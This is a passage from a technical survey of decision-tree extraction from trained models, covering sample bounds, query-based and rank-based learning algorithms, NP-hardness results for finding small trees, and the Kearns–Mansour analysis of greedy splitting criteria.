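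Perfect distillation is a demanding condition, though. When the number of possible inputs is finite, the same argument shows that G must contain every function in F, and the algorithm needs no samples. Trees of unlimited size meet this condition for networks over 50 Boolean features, but an exact tree may need up to 2^50 leaves. Trees with 16 leaves meet it only if every source model in F computes the same function as one of those trees. Boix-Adserà notes that the theorem does not cover a target class that grows as ε and δ shrink, so it excludes the common case where a user accepts a larger tree for higher fidelity.

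The theorem also does not provide a fast algorithm. Finding g_j may mean searching the whole of G and comparing candidates with f on every input in X_j. But in some cases extraction also takes little computation. Suppose a network's output depends on only k of its n Boolean features. Given two inputs with different outputs, an extractor can find a feature that matters in about log₂ n runs of the model by changing half of the differing features at a time. Using earlier work on query learning, Boix-Adserà shows that an extractor can recover the function exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, without any samples from D. This takes on the order of k log n + 2^k log(1/δ) runs. For n = 50, k = 5 and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 124, ignoring constant factors. Learning such a function from noisy random examples probably takes on the order of n^k steps, or about 300 million.

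*Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) studies how access to a source model's hidden layer can help a second neural network learn sparse parity, where the output depends on whether an odd number of k unknown features are true. The paper gives a lower bound on the samples needed when the second network trains only against the finished source model, and an upper bound for when it trains first against the hidden layer. The source model's first-layer weights are much larger on the k relevant features than on the others. The first training step passes this difference to the second network, which therefore finds the relevant features before it has to learn the parity. An extractor that can choose its inputs could find these features by the halving search just described, so the lower bound does not apply to it.

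*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends Boix-Adserà's framework to combinatorial optimisation. Its bounds grow with the number of dimensions in the source model's internal representation, and it recommends using the smallest representation that still encodes the intermediate results the method needs.

### Samples for a repeatable tree

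Two runs of an extractor on the same source model can give different trees with almost the same fidelity because they used different random inputs. This is a problem for anyone who reads the first test in the tree as the most important factor in the model's predictions. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) introduced a way to generate enough inputs at each node that a second run would probably choose the same split.

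Their method scores splits by the Gini index, a measure of how mixed the labels are after the split, and compares the best split with each rival. Let Δ be the observed gap between two scores and σ²/m the variance of that gap with m inputs. The gap in a second, independent sample is then approximately normal, with mean Δ and variance 2σ²/m. The factor of two is there because both samples contain random error. The chance that the rival wins the second time is below α when

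m > 2z²σ²/Δ²,

where z is the normal cut-off for α (1.28 for α = 0.1). With σ = 0.5, a gap of 0.01 requires about 8,200 inputs and a gap of 0.001 about 820,000. To allow for several rivals, the method adds up their chances of winning and generates more inputs until the sum is below α or the sample reaches a set limit.

The method generates inputs by adding a little random noise to real ones, which preserves much of the dependence between features that TREPAN's sampling loses. At lower nodes, it starts from the real inputs that reached the node and checks that the altered versions still satisfy the conditions on the path.

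Zhou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five features. The source model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, and they extracted a five-level tree from the same forest 100 times. With a limit of one million inputs per node, all 100 runs gave the same structure, while lower limits gave several. Average agreement with the forest was about 95 per cent and hardly improved as the limit rose. Extracting the same tree every time can therefore require far more inputs than extracting a faithful one. The hardest choices are between splits with nearly equal scores, where picking the wrong one makes little difference at that node.

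They also applied the method to 836 people's answers to an 88-question questionnaire for severe depression. Even with up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs. That tree needs answers to at most five questions per person, and it agreed with the forest about 90 per cent of the time. With so many questions to choose from, the best splits may have been too close to tell apart with any practical sample size.

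This test depends on how a greedy learner grows a tree. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) applies the same calculation to complete models, including rule lists. The method produces many candidates, groups trees that test the same features in the same positions, and compares the best member of each group on fresh inputs. The gap is now the difference in average loss, which for classification can be the difference in fidelity. If two trees have fidelities of 95 and 94 per cent and give different answers on 5 per cent of inputs, separating them at α = 0.1 takes about 1,640 inputs. Larger samples can also make more complex trees competitive, so the method limits tree depth as well as sample size.

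Both methods hold the source model fixed. A forest trained on a different 836 people might lead to a different tree, and only more training data, not more generated inputs, can reduce that uncertainty.

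## How long it takes to find a faithful tree

The finite-class bound applies only once the extractor has found a tree that agrees with the source model on the whole sample. Suppose the source model computes the same function as some tree with s leaves, so such a tree exists. With 16 leaves and 50 Boolean features, there are about 1.9 × 10^37 candidates, far too many to try one by one.

Dynamic programming is faster. A subtree only has to handle inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to it, and n Boolean features allow 3^n sets of conditions. For each set, a dynamic program finds the smallest tree that fits the examples satisfying it. It starts with the sets that contain the most conditions and uses those trees to build the rest, ending with the smallest tree that fits the whole sample. But for 50 features, 3^n is about 7 × 10^23. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is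 NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) knew of no faster algorithm for trees that grow with the number of features that works for every input distribution and never returns a tree larger than necessary.

### Searching by rank

The search can be much faster if the extractor may return a larger tree. *Learning decision trees from random examples* (Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989) gives such a search, which measures trees by their rank. A single leaf has rank 0. If the two subtrees below a test have different ranks, the whole tree has the higher rank. If their ranks are equal, the whole tree has that rank plus one.

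The seven-leaf tree for Craven's five-feature network has rank 2. Each test on x5 has two leaves below it, so it has rank 1. Each test on x3 has a leaf on one side and a test on x5 on the other, so it also has rank 1. The test on x2 joins two subtrees of rank 1, which gives it rank 2. The root has this subtree on one side and a leaf on the other, so the rank stays at 2.

Rank measures how bushy a tree is. If every test has a leaf on at least one side, the tree has rank 1, however deep it is. A tree of rank r must contain a test whose two subtrees both have rank r − 1, so the smallest such tree is the complete one with 2^r leaves. A tree with s leaves therefore has rank at most log₂ s, which is 4 for 16 leaves.

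Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes a set of labelled examples and a limit r, and looks for a tree of rank at most r that fits them all:

1. If all the examples have the same label, return a leaf with that label. Otherwise, if r = 0, report failure.
2. Choose a feature that takes both values among the examples, split the examples by its value, and search each half for a tree of rank at most r − 1.
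3. If both searches succeed, join the two trees under a test on that feature and return the result.
4. If only one succeeds, search the other half again with the limit r. Return the joined tree if this works, and report failure if it does not.
5. If both fail, return to step 2 with another feature. Report failure when no features remain.

If the rank is unknown, the extractor runs the search with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on until a search succeeds. On all 32 inputs of Craven's network, the searches with r = 0 and r = 1 fail. With r = 2, the extractor tries x1 first. All the examples with x1 false have label 0, so they become a leaf. No tree of rank 1 fits the other half, so the extractor searches it again with r = 2. It then tries x2, finds a tree of rank 1 on each side, and returns the seven-leaf tree.

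Step 4 saves most of the time, because a failure there ends the search without trying any other feature. Stopping is safe because a tree of rank r that fitted all the examples would also fit the half that failed. Elomaa (1996), in *Tools and Techniques for Decision Tree Learning*, noticed a small gap in the original proof of this. The tree that fits all the examples may test the feature chosen in step 2, which no longer varies within that half. Elomaa closed the gap by replacing each such test with the subtree for the value that the half's examples share, which cannot raise the rank.

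Let T(i, r) be the longest time the search can take when i features still vary. The extractor tries at most i features, with two searches for each, and repeats at most one search at the higher limit. Apart from the time spent on splitting the examples,

T(i, r) ≤ 2i · T(i − 1, r − 1) + T(i − 1, r).

Expanding the last term repeatedly gives the sum of 2j · T(j − 1, r − 1) over all j up to i. The factors 2j add up to i(i + 1), so each extra unit of rank multiplies the time by at most (n + 1)². Ehrenfeucht and Haussler thus obtain a bound of O(m(n + 1)^(2r)) for m examples. Since r is at most log₂ s, the time per example is n^O(log s).

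For 50 features and rank 4, (n + 1)^(2r) is about 4.6 × 10^13. Doubling the number of features multiplies that by about 240, and doubling the number of leaves multiplies it by 2,601. For a fixed number of leaves, s, the time is polynomial in n. If s grows in proportion to n, the time is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

The tree has the lowest possible rank, but it may be much larger than the target. With 50 features, a tree of rank 4 can have up to 251,176 leaves, which is the number of ways to choose at most four of the 50 features. This also affects the sample size, because the extractor now chooses from a much larger class. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's theorem requires

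(1/ε)((en/r)^r ln(8n) + ln(1/δ))

examples, where e ≈ 2.718. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is about 160 million, compared with 1,778 for an extractor that always returns at most 16 leaves. Simon, in *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees*, showed that 251,176 is also the largest number of inputs that trees of rank 4 can label in every possible way. A learner that has to cope with every target of rank 4 therefore needs a sample roughly proportional to that number. Models that match a 16-leaf tree are only a small part of this class, so the algorithm pays for generality that the extractor does not need.

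Elomaa turned the method into a practical learner called Rank, which handles features with several values and tolerates some wrong labels. Its overall accuracy matched C4.5's on a range of real data sets. Those tests used ordinary data instead of a source model's outputs, but they suggest that the search takes far less time in practice than its worst-case bound.

The same theory applies to some source models that no small tree matches. Suppose one rule set (an OR of ANDs) describes the inputs with output 1, another describes those with output 0, and the number of rules in each is polynomial in n. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm then learns the function in n^O((log n)²) time.

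### What queries add

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm only needs random labelled inputs, and there are reasons to doubt that random inputs alone allow anything much faster. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, point to an earlier proof about algorithms that use examples only to estimate averages. Such algorithms need n^Ω(log n) time to learn trees of polynomial size, even when all inputs are equally likely. (The notation Ω(·) gives a lower bound, again ignoring constant factors.)

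Queries remove this barrier if the output need not be a tree. Bshouty's algorithm, from *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993), uses membership and equivalence queries and takes time polynomial in n and s. The output is the three-layer circuit that Craven discussed, an AND of several parts, each of which is an OR of ANDs. Every part has a reference input, on which the source model outputs 0. The learner starts with the hypothesis "always 1" and uses each counterexample in one of two ways:

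- If the model outputs 0 and the hypothesis outputs 1, the counterexample becomes the reference input of a new part, which at first always outputs 0.
- If the model outputs 1 and the hypothesis outputs 0, the learner takes each part that outputs 0 on the counterexample. It changes the counterexample's features one at a time to match the part's reference input, and keeps every change that leaves the model's output at 1. When no more changes are possible, the features that still differ from the reference input form a new AND in that part.

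On Craven's network, the first counterexample might be the input with every feature false, which becomes a reference input. The next might be the input with every feature true. Turning off x5, x4 and x3 leaves the network's output at 1, but turning off x1 or x2 after that changes it to 0. The first part therefore gains "x1 and x2". One possible run continues like this through ten equivalence queries in total and ends with

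((x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)) and (x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x5),

which matches the network on all 32 inputs.

The number of leaves in the matching tree limits how many counterexamples the learner can receive. Each new reference input reaches a 0-leaf that no earlier one reached, and each part gains at most one AND for every 1-leaf. With 16 leaves, there are at most 8 × 8 = 64 ANDs, and the learner makes at most 73 equivalence queries. With 50 features, finding one AND takes at most 1,275 runs of the model, so finding all of them takes at most 81,600. Angluin's random tests can replace the equivalence queries, using about 42,000 labelled inputs for ε = δ = 0.05. The total is at most about 123,000 runs, whatever the input distribution. An extractor could easily make that many runs, if its user accepted a circuit in place of a tree.

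If the matching tree is shallow, an extractor can recover its function from membership queries alone. If two trees of depth d compute different functions, they disagree on at least a fraction 1/2^(2d) of all inputs, so uniformly random inputs eventually reveal any error. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) cites an algorithm by Feldman that makes about 2^(2d) log n queries for n features, ignoring smaller factors, and improves on it. A 16-leaf tree can have any depth from 4 to 15. For 50 features, the expression is about 1,400 at depth 4 and about six billion at depth 15.

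### A small tree when inputs are uniform

Blanc and colleagues found a faster way to obtain an actual tree with at most s leaves when all inputs are equally likely. Their method relies on each feature's influence, the probability that flipping that feature in a random input changes the source model's output. An extractor can estimate influence by querying the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature.

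A small tree cannot have many influential features. Flipping a feature changes the output only if the tree tests that feature on the input's path, and a uniformly random input passes through at most log₂ s tests on average. The features' influences therefore add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ features can have influence at least τ.

The extractor can also ignore the other features. If a node tests a feature whose influence on the inputs reaching that node is below τ, replacing the node with the better of its two subtrees changes the answer for at most a fraction τ/2 of those inputs. Blanc and colleagues show that pruning the whole tree in this way adds at most (τ/2) log₂ s to its error, so setting τ to 2ε/log₂ s keeps the added error within ε. Some tree with at most s leaves is therefore almost perfectly faithful and tests only influential features. At any node, there are at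 most (log₂ s)²/(2ε) such features to choose from.

The tree does not have to be deep either. With uniform inputs, all the leaves below depth log₂(s/ε) together receive at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Searching this restricted set of trees takes time

Õ(n²) · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)),

where Õ also leaves out logarithmic factors. If s is polynomial in n and ε is not too small, this is n^O(log log n), which Blanc and colleagues call almost polynomial. For a million features, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is only about 4.3.

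The gain appears only on large problems. For 16 leaves and ε = 0.05, the limit on influential features is 160, so with 50 features the extractor may not be able to exclude any of them. The method still has an advantage over the greedy learner that Blanc, Lange and Tan analysed in *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019). That learner always tests the most influential feature, and on some targets it grows a tree far larger than s, which this method avoids.

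Blanc and colleagues' method needs queries to measure a feature's influence unless the source model is monotone, meaning that turning a feature on never changes the output from 1 to 0. For a monotone model, a feature's influence is the average output with it on minus the average with it off, and random labelled inputs are enough to estimate this. Mehta and Raghavan's earlier *Decision Tree Approximations of Boolean Functions* gives a method for functions in general that uses uniformly random examples and returns a tree of at most s leaves, but it takes quasi-polynomial time.

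The table compares these methods for a fixed ε and δ.

| Method | Access to the model | Input distribution | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Random labelled inputs | Any | 2^O(n) | Tree with at most s leaves |
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler | Random labelled inputs | Any | n^O(log s) | Tree with up to n^O(log s) leaves |
| Mehta and Raghavan | Random labelled inputs | Uniform | n^O(log s) | Tree with at most s leaves |
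| Bshouty | Membership and equivalence queries | Any | Polynomial in n and s | AND of ORs of ANDs |
| Blanc and colleagues | Membership queries | Uniform | Polynomial in n, times s^O(log log s) | Tree with at most s leaves |

In *Open Problem* (2022), Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan ask other researchers to determine whether polynomial time is possible for uniform inputs.

### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

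None of these methods finds a tree of at most s leaves in polynomial time for every input distribution, and probably no method can, even with queries. Koch and colleagues proved that such a method could be used to solve SAT in randomised polynomial time. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

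The proof uses another NP-complete problem, vertex cover. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. For instance, if three vertices are joined in a row, the middle one covers both edges. For some constant δ > 0 (not the failure probability), it is NP-hard even to distinguish graphs that have a cover of k vertices from graphs that need (1 + δ)k.

Koch and colleagues turn a graph with m edges into a source model with one Boolean feature for each vertex. The model outputs 1 if exactly two features are true and an edge joins their vertices. In any matching tree, the path followed by the all-false input must test at least one end of every edge, so the vertices tested on it form a vertex cover. If the path missed both ends of some edge, the input with only those two features true would reach the same leaf, although the model outputs 1 on that input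 and 0 on the all-false one. Each edge also requires another test, off this path, on its second end. If the smallest vertex cover has k vertices, the tree therefore needs at least k + m internal nodes.

Conversely, a cover of k vertices gives a tree with at most k + m + mn internal nodes. This tree tests the vertices of the cover in turn until it finds one that is true. It then tests that vertex's neighbours, and finally checks that all the other vertices are false.

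The term mn is so much larger than the difference between k and (1 + δ)k that the bounds cannot tell the two apart. Koch and colleagues therefore add ℓ further blocks of n features to the model in a way that raises the lower bound to (ℓ + 1)(k + m) but the upper bound only to (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn. If no vertex has more than d edges, an ℓ somewhat above dn/δ makes the multiplied difference larger than mn, so the size of the smallest tree shows whether the graph has a cover of k vertices.

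Earlier hardness proofs, which covered only learners given random examples, built the answer to the hard problem into the target function, so nobody could answer queries about the function without first solving the problem. But the edge model is defined using only the list of edges, so queries about it are easy to answer.

So far, the tree has had to match the model on every input. If inputs were uniform and a small error were allowed, the basic edge model would be trivial to imitate. A graph with 50 vertices has at most 1,225 edges, so a single leaf that always outputs 0 would be wrong on at most about one input in 10^12. Koch and colleagues instead build a distribution over a small set of inputs that force a tree to be large. Their theorem applies to extractors that must succeed under every distribution, so it does not conflict with the almost polynomial method for uniform inputs.

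The theorem holds even if the extractor has a complete description of the model and the distribution, and even if that description is a decision tree. Access to a network's weights therefore doesn't remove the difficulty in general, so the polynomial-time method that reads a network's activations needs further assumptions. An extractor also can't always find out quickly whether a small tree exists, because the proof rules out even efficient tests that only have to distinguish models with a matching tree of size s from models that every tree of that size approximates badly.

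The proof gives a weaker lower bound on running time than the word "exponential", which Koch and colleagues use for it, might suggest. It turns a formula with n variables into a model with roughly n² features. If SAT takes exponential time, extraction from a model with N features then takes at least about 2^√N steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. That is still far more than quasi-polynomial, and Koch and colleagues list finding a reduction that produces fewer features as an open problem.

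### Allowing a somewhat larger tree

A user who wants a readable tree would rarely insist on the smallest one. For the edge models in the 2023 proof, a somewhat larger tree is easy to find if one knows the graph. A simple greedy algorithm finds a vertex cover at most twice the minimum size. The smallest cover never has more vertices than the graph has edges, so when ℓ is large, the tree built from the greedy cover is at most about 1.5 times the size of the smallest tree.

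Koch, Strassle and Tan (*Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, 2024) therefore had to make the models harder. Their combined model takes r copies of the edge model, each with its own features, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the copies do. If each copy has a tree with s leaves, attaching a tree for the second copy to every leaf of the first, and so on, gives a tree for the combined model with s^r leaves. Most of the proof shows that no much smaller tree closely approximates the combined model. A gap of 1 + δ between the two kinds of graph then grows to about (1 + δ)^r. If δ were 0.1, 25 copies would give a factor of more than ten.

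They used this construction to prove that finding a tree with at most Cs leaves is NP-hard for every constant C. Under the stronger assumption that no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm solves SAT, no polynomial-time extractor can guarantee even a tree within a factor of 2^((log s)^γ) of the smallest size, for any constant γ below 1.

However, these results apply only at extremely high fidelity. The 2024 proof gives a positive lower bound on tree size only if the fidelity error is below 4^(−r) for r copies, which is about 10^(−15) for 25 copies. Even for a single copy, the error must be below δ/4. Both theorems show that some constant error is hard to reach but do not give its value, so they do not establish that 95 per cent fidelity is hard to achieve.

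They also leave a wide gap below Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's guarantee, which allows trees of n^O(log s) leaves. Koch, Strassle and Tan closed this gap in separate work for learners with only random examples, under a stronger assumption. In the 2023 paper on queries, they conjectured that even with queries, no algorithm can find an accurate tree of any size in n^o(log s) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than log s.

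PAC learning with queries is also NP-hard for ORs of ANDs, the usual form of an unordered rule set, as Feldman proved in 2006. Koch and colleagues knew of no other NP-hardness result for PAC learning with queries before their own.

### Checking rules against a network

Researchers in rule extraction had made hardness claims long before these proofs. Later surveys credit Mostefa Golea with showing in 1996 that extracting rules from trained networks and learning rules directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases. As the surveys state it, the claim does not specify a rule language, an input distribution or a permitted error, so it is hard to tell which extractors it covers.

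*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies a different task, checking whether given rules hold for a network on every input. This problem is co-NP-complete both for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and for Boolean networks, whose units are either on or off. This means that when the rules don't hold, there is a short proof that some input breaks one, but a fast general algorithm for checking rules would also give a fast algorithm for SAT.

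Wurm proves hardness for ReLU networks by building a network from a logical formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and two units represent the variable and its negation. Further units check each clause of the formula, and the output reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true of the network exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Someone who claims that a rule fails can list which units are active at an input that breaks it. The remaining conditions are then all linear, so a standard algorithm can check them in polynomial time.

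This confirms Craven's point that subset queries are hard to answer for networks with hidden layers. Exact equivalence queries are just as hard, even for a tree with one leaf. A Boolean network can compute any logical formula, so checking that it always outputs 0 means checking that no input satisfies the formula. Estimating fidelity avoids the problem because inputs too rare to turn up in a large sample hardly affect fidelity, as with Angluin's hidden string.

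Wurm also asked whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that it leaves at most one possible output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard for ordinary if-then rules. An extractor that produces a tree doesn't need to check either property, because each input follows exactly one path to a leaf with one label.

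Wurm proved that when a ReLU network's output is a number that varies continuously, a finite, consistent set of if-then rules can determine that output everywhere only if the network computes a constant. For any other network, he finds a region where the output slopes and each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. Shifting the outputs slightly inside that region gives a different network that obeys the same rules. The argument depends on the output varying continuously, so it does not apply to a classifier's labels, which a finite set of rules can determine completely.

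### From the worst case to ordinary networks

NP-hardness describes how running time grows with problem size. In Koch and colleagues' proofs, the trees grow with the number of features, but people who want to read a tree usually fix its size. With a limit of 16 leaves, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's search takes time polynomial in the number of features. Trying every possible tree does too, but it is far too slow to be useful. The difficulty for readable trees is the size of the exponent, which the hardness theorems do not address.

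The hard source models are also unusual. They encode graphs for which vertex cover is difficult, and the input distribution concentrates on the few inputs that expose the difficulty. There is no obvious reason why training a network on medical records or telephone faults would produce anything similar, though the theorems do not rule it out. Worst-case hardness is often a poor guide to typical cases. SAT is NP-complete, for example, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables.

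Real inputs are rarely uniform either, so the most favourable result in the table does not apply directly to ordinary networks. Koch and colleagues suggest studying how the difficulty depends on the distribution's complexity, to find efficient algorithms for as many distributions as possible.

Experiments with existing extractors cannot easily settle how hard it is to find faithful trees for ordinary networks. Nobody knows how faithful a tree of the same size as TREPAN's could have been on Craven's tasks. TREPAN's remaining errors might come from its greedy search missing a better tree that exists, but they might also come from its artificial inputs or from networks that no tree of that size can match.

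## Why greedy tree growing can reach high fidelity

C4.5, CART and TREPAN grow trees greedily, choosing one test at a time and never revisiting it. This approach works badly on some source models. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is true, and all inputs are equally likely. A tree with four leaves matches the model, but neither feature predicts the output better than chance until the tree has tested the other. Kearns, in *Boosting Theory Towards Practice*, notes that C4.5 and CART may then build a complete tree over all the input features before they do better than chance.

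A guarantee for greedy growing therefore needs an assumption that excludes such models. *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms* (Kearns and Mansour, 1996) assumes that some available test always predicts the output slightly better than chance. It proves that greedy growing then reaches any fidelity below 100 per cent, and bounds the size of the tree.

### Weak learning and boosting

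A PAC learner must be able to reach any error ε the user asks for. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, but it must do so on every input distribution. Kearns and Valiant, who introduced weak learning, asked whether every class of functions with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient PAC learner. Schapire (1990) proved that it does in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*. Boosting is the name for methods that turn weak hypotheses into an accurate one.

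Schapire's method trains the weak learner three times and takes a majority vote of the resulting hypotheses. The first run uses the original distribution. The second uses inputs filtered so that the first hypothesis is right on only about half of them, which removes its advantage over random guessing. The third uses only inputs on which the first two hypotheses disagree. If each hypothesis has error at most α on its own distribution, the vote has error at most 3α² − 2α³, so an error of 0.4 becomes at most 0.352. The vote can then serve as the weak hypothesis in another round. Starting from 0.4, five rounds bring the error below 0.03, with up to 243 hypotheses in the final vote.

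For trees, the weak hypotheses are the tests at the internal nodes. Let F be the set of tests that the extractor may use. The source model f satisfies the weak-hypothesis assumption with advantage γ if, for every distribution over the inputs, some test h in F has

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ 1/2 − γ.

With γ = 0.1, some test must be right at least 60 per cent of the time.

Kearns and Mansour's proof requires this only for the balanced distribution at each leaf. This is the distribution of inputs that reach the leaf, reweighted so that the model outputs 1 on exactly half of the total weight. The algorithm never has to construct it, because it appears only in the proof.

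Craven's five-feature network satisfies this version of the assumption with γ = 0.1. The proof gives x1 two votes and "x2", "x3" and "not x5" one vote each. When the network outputs 1, x1 and at least two of the other three conditions are true, so at least four of the five votes are for 1. When it outputs 0, at most three votes are for 1, so at least two are for 0. On a balanced distribution, at least (4/5 + 2/5)/2 = 60 per cent of the votes are correct on average, so at least one of the four conditions must be right at least that often. On at least one balanced distribution, no single feature does better than 60 per cent.

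### How TopDown chooses its splits

Kearns and Mansour analyse a simplified greedy learner called TopDown. For each leaf ℓ, let w(ℓ) be the probability that an input reaches it and q(ℓ) the fraction of those inputs on which the source model outputs 1. If each leaf predicts the more common output, the tree's fidelity error is the sum of w(ℓ) · min(q(ℓ), 1 − q(ℓ)) over all leaves.

TopDown does not minimise this error directly. It uses a splitting criterion G, a symmetric, concave function that equals 0 at q = 0 and q = 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at q = 1/2. The potential of a tree T is

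G(T) = Σ w(ℓ) · G(q(ℓ)).

Because G is concave, G(q) is at least 2 min(q, 1 − q), so the fidelity error is never more than half the potential. TopDown works as follows:

1. Start with a single leaf.
2. For every leaf and every test in F, compute how much the potential would fall if the test replaced the leaf.
3. Make the split with the largest fall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree has the chosen number of internal nodes.

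Kearns and Mansour compare three criteria. CART uses the Gini criterion, 4q(1 − q). C4.5 uses the entropy, −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Their analysis suggested the third, 2√(q(1 − q)). *Applying the Weak Learning Framework to Understand and Improve C4.5* (Dietterich, Kearns and Mansour, 1996) then tried it in C4.5.

The table shows a run of TopDown on Craven's network with the third criterion, single-feature tests and uniform inputs. Each advantage is measured for the chosen test on the balanced distribution at its leaf. Several choices involved ties.

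| Split | Advantage | Fidelity error | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one leaf) | – | 0.25 | 0.866 |
| x1 at the root | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| x2, where x1 is true | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.433 |
| x3, where x1 and x2 are true | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.342 |
| x5, where x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.217 |
| x3, where x1 is true and x2 is false | 0.33 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| x5, where x1 and x3 are true and x2 is false | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

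The result is the seven-leaf tree that matches the network exactly. Three of the six splits, including the first, leave the error unchanged, but all three lower the potential. A learner that scored splits by error alone would measure no improvement from testing x1 first. In general, a split lowers the error only if the more common output differs between the two new leaves, and a weak advantage does not guarantee that.

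### What a weak test does at one leaf

The proof first shows that a test with advantage γ on the balanced distribution must partly separate the model's outputs. Consider a leaf where the model outputs 1 on a fraction q of the inputs. A test h sends a fraction τ of the leaf's inputs to one side, where the model outputs 1 on a fraction r, and the rest to the other side, where it outputs 1 on a fraction p. Splitting the inputs doesn't change the overall fraction, so q = (1 − τ)p + τr. Suppose r is the larger of the two fractions and h = 1 on that side.

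On the balanced distribution, each input with output 1 has its probability divided by 2q, and each input with output 0 has it divided by 2(1 − q). The test errs when h = 1 and f = 0, or when h = 0 and f = 1. Its error is therefore

τ(1 − r)/(2(1 − q)) + (q − τr)/(2q) = 1/2 − τ(r − q)/(2q(1 − q)).

The equation for q also gives r − q = (1 − τ)(r − p). If the test has error at most 1/2 − γ, then

τ(1 − τ)(r − p) ≥ 2γq(1 − q).

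In their lemma, Kearns and Mansour round the right-hand side down to γq(1 − q), which weakens the constants in their later bounds. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) states the same condition in statistical terms. The left-hand side is the covariance between the test and the output, and q(1 − q) is the output's variance.

Without balancing, this step would fail. If a leaf has q = 0.7, a test that always outputs 1 is right 70 per cent of the time, so it satisfies the assumption on the original distribution. But it sends every input the same way and leaves the potential unchanged. On the balanced distribution, its advantage is zero, so it no longer satisfies the assumption.

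The inequality sets a minimum fall in potential. Before the split, the leaf contributes w · G(q), and afterwards its two children contribute w · ((1 − τ)G(p) + τG(r)). Since q lies between p and r, the fall depends on how strongly G curves between those points. For the Gini criterion, the fall is exactly w · 4τ(1 − τ)(r − p)². By the inequality, this is at least w · 64γ²(q(1 − q))², and the worst case is an even split, τ = 1/2. For small γ, Kearns and Mansour place the worst case for the other two criteria between τ = 0.4 and τ = 0.6.

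If γ = 0.1 and an even split only just meets the inequality, then r − p = 0.8q(1 − q). For example, the children of a leaf with q = 0.1 have fractions 0.064 and 0.136. The next table shows how much of the leaf's potential such a split removes.

| q at the leaf | Gini | Entropy | 2√(q(1 − q)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
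| 0.001 | 0.016% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Gini falls the most when the two outputs are equally common, but its relative fall shrinks almost in proportion to q as the leaf becomes purer. The relative fall in entropy shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/q), and that of the third criterion stays at about 2 per cent.

A short calculation explains why. Let a be the probability that h = 1 among inputs with output 1, and c the same probability among inputs with output 0. Splitting the leaf with the third criterion multiplies its potential by

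√(ac) + √((1 − a)(1 − c)),

which does not involve q at all. An advantage of γ means that a − c is at least 2γ, and the expression is then at most √(1 − 4γ²). Every split with advantage γ therefore removes at least a fraction 1 − √(1 − 4γ²) of the leaf's potential, which is slightly more than 2γ². For γ = 0.1 this is 2.02 per cent. Kearns and Mansour's own proof, which uses Taylor series, guarantees γ²/16, about a thirtieth as much.

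### From one split to the size of the tree

A tree with t leaves must have at least one leaf that holds 1/t or more of the total potential. If a split removes a fraction κ of that leaf's potential, the total falls by at least κ/t of its value. TopDown chooses the split with the largest fall, so it does at least as well. Over many splits, the potential is at most

(1 − κ)(1 − κ/2)(1 − κ/3) … (1 − κ/t).

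The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t grows like ln t, so this product is at most about t^(−κ). It falls below ε once t reaches (1/ε)^(1/κ), which is (1/ε)^(1/(2γ²)) when κ = 2γ². Kearns and Mansour's theorem has a larger constant in the exponent and requires (1/ε)^(32/γ²) splits.

For Gini and entropy, κ shrinks as the leaves become purer, so the trees have to be larger. The numbers of splits that suffice are:

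- **Gini:** (1/ε)^O(1/(γ²ε²))
- **Entropy:** (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)/γ²)
- **2√(q(1 − q)):** (1/ε)^O(1/γ²)

For a fixed γ, only the bound for the third criterion is polynomial in 1/ε. The bound for entropy grows somewhat faster than any polynomial, and the bound for Gini is exponential. Kearns and Mansour prove a slightly better bound for Gini, 2^O(1/(γ²ε²)), than the one listed here.

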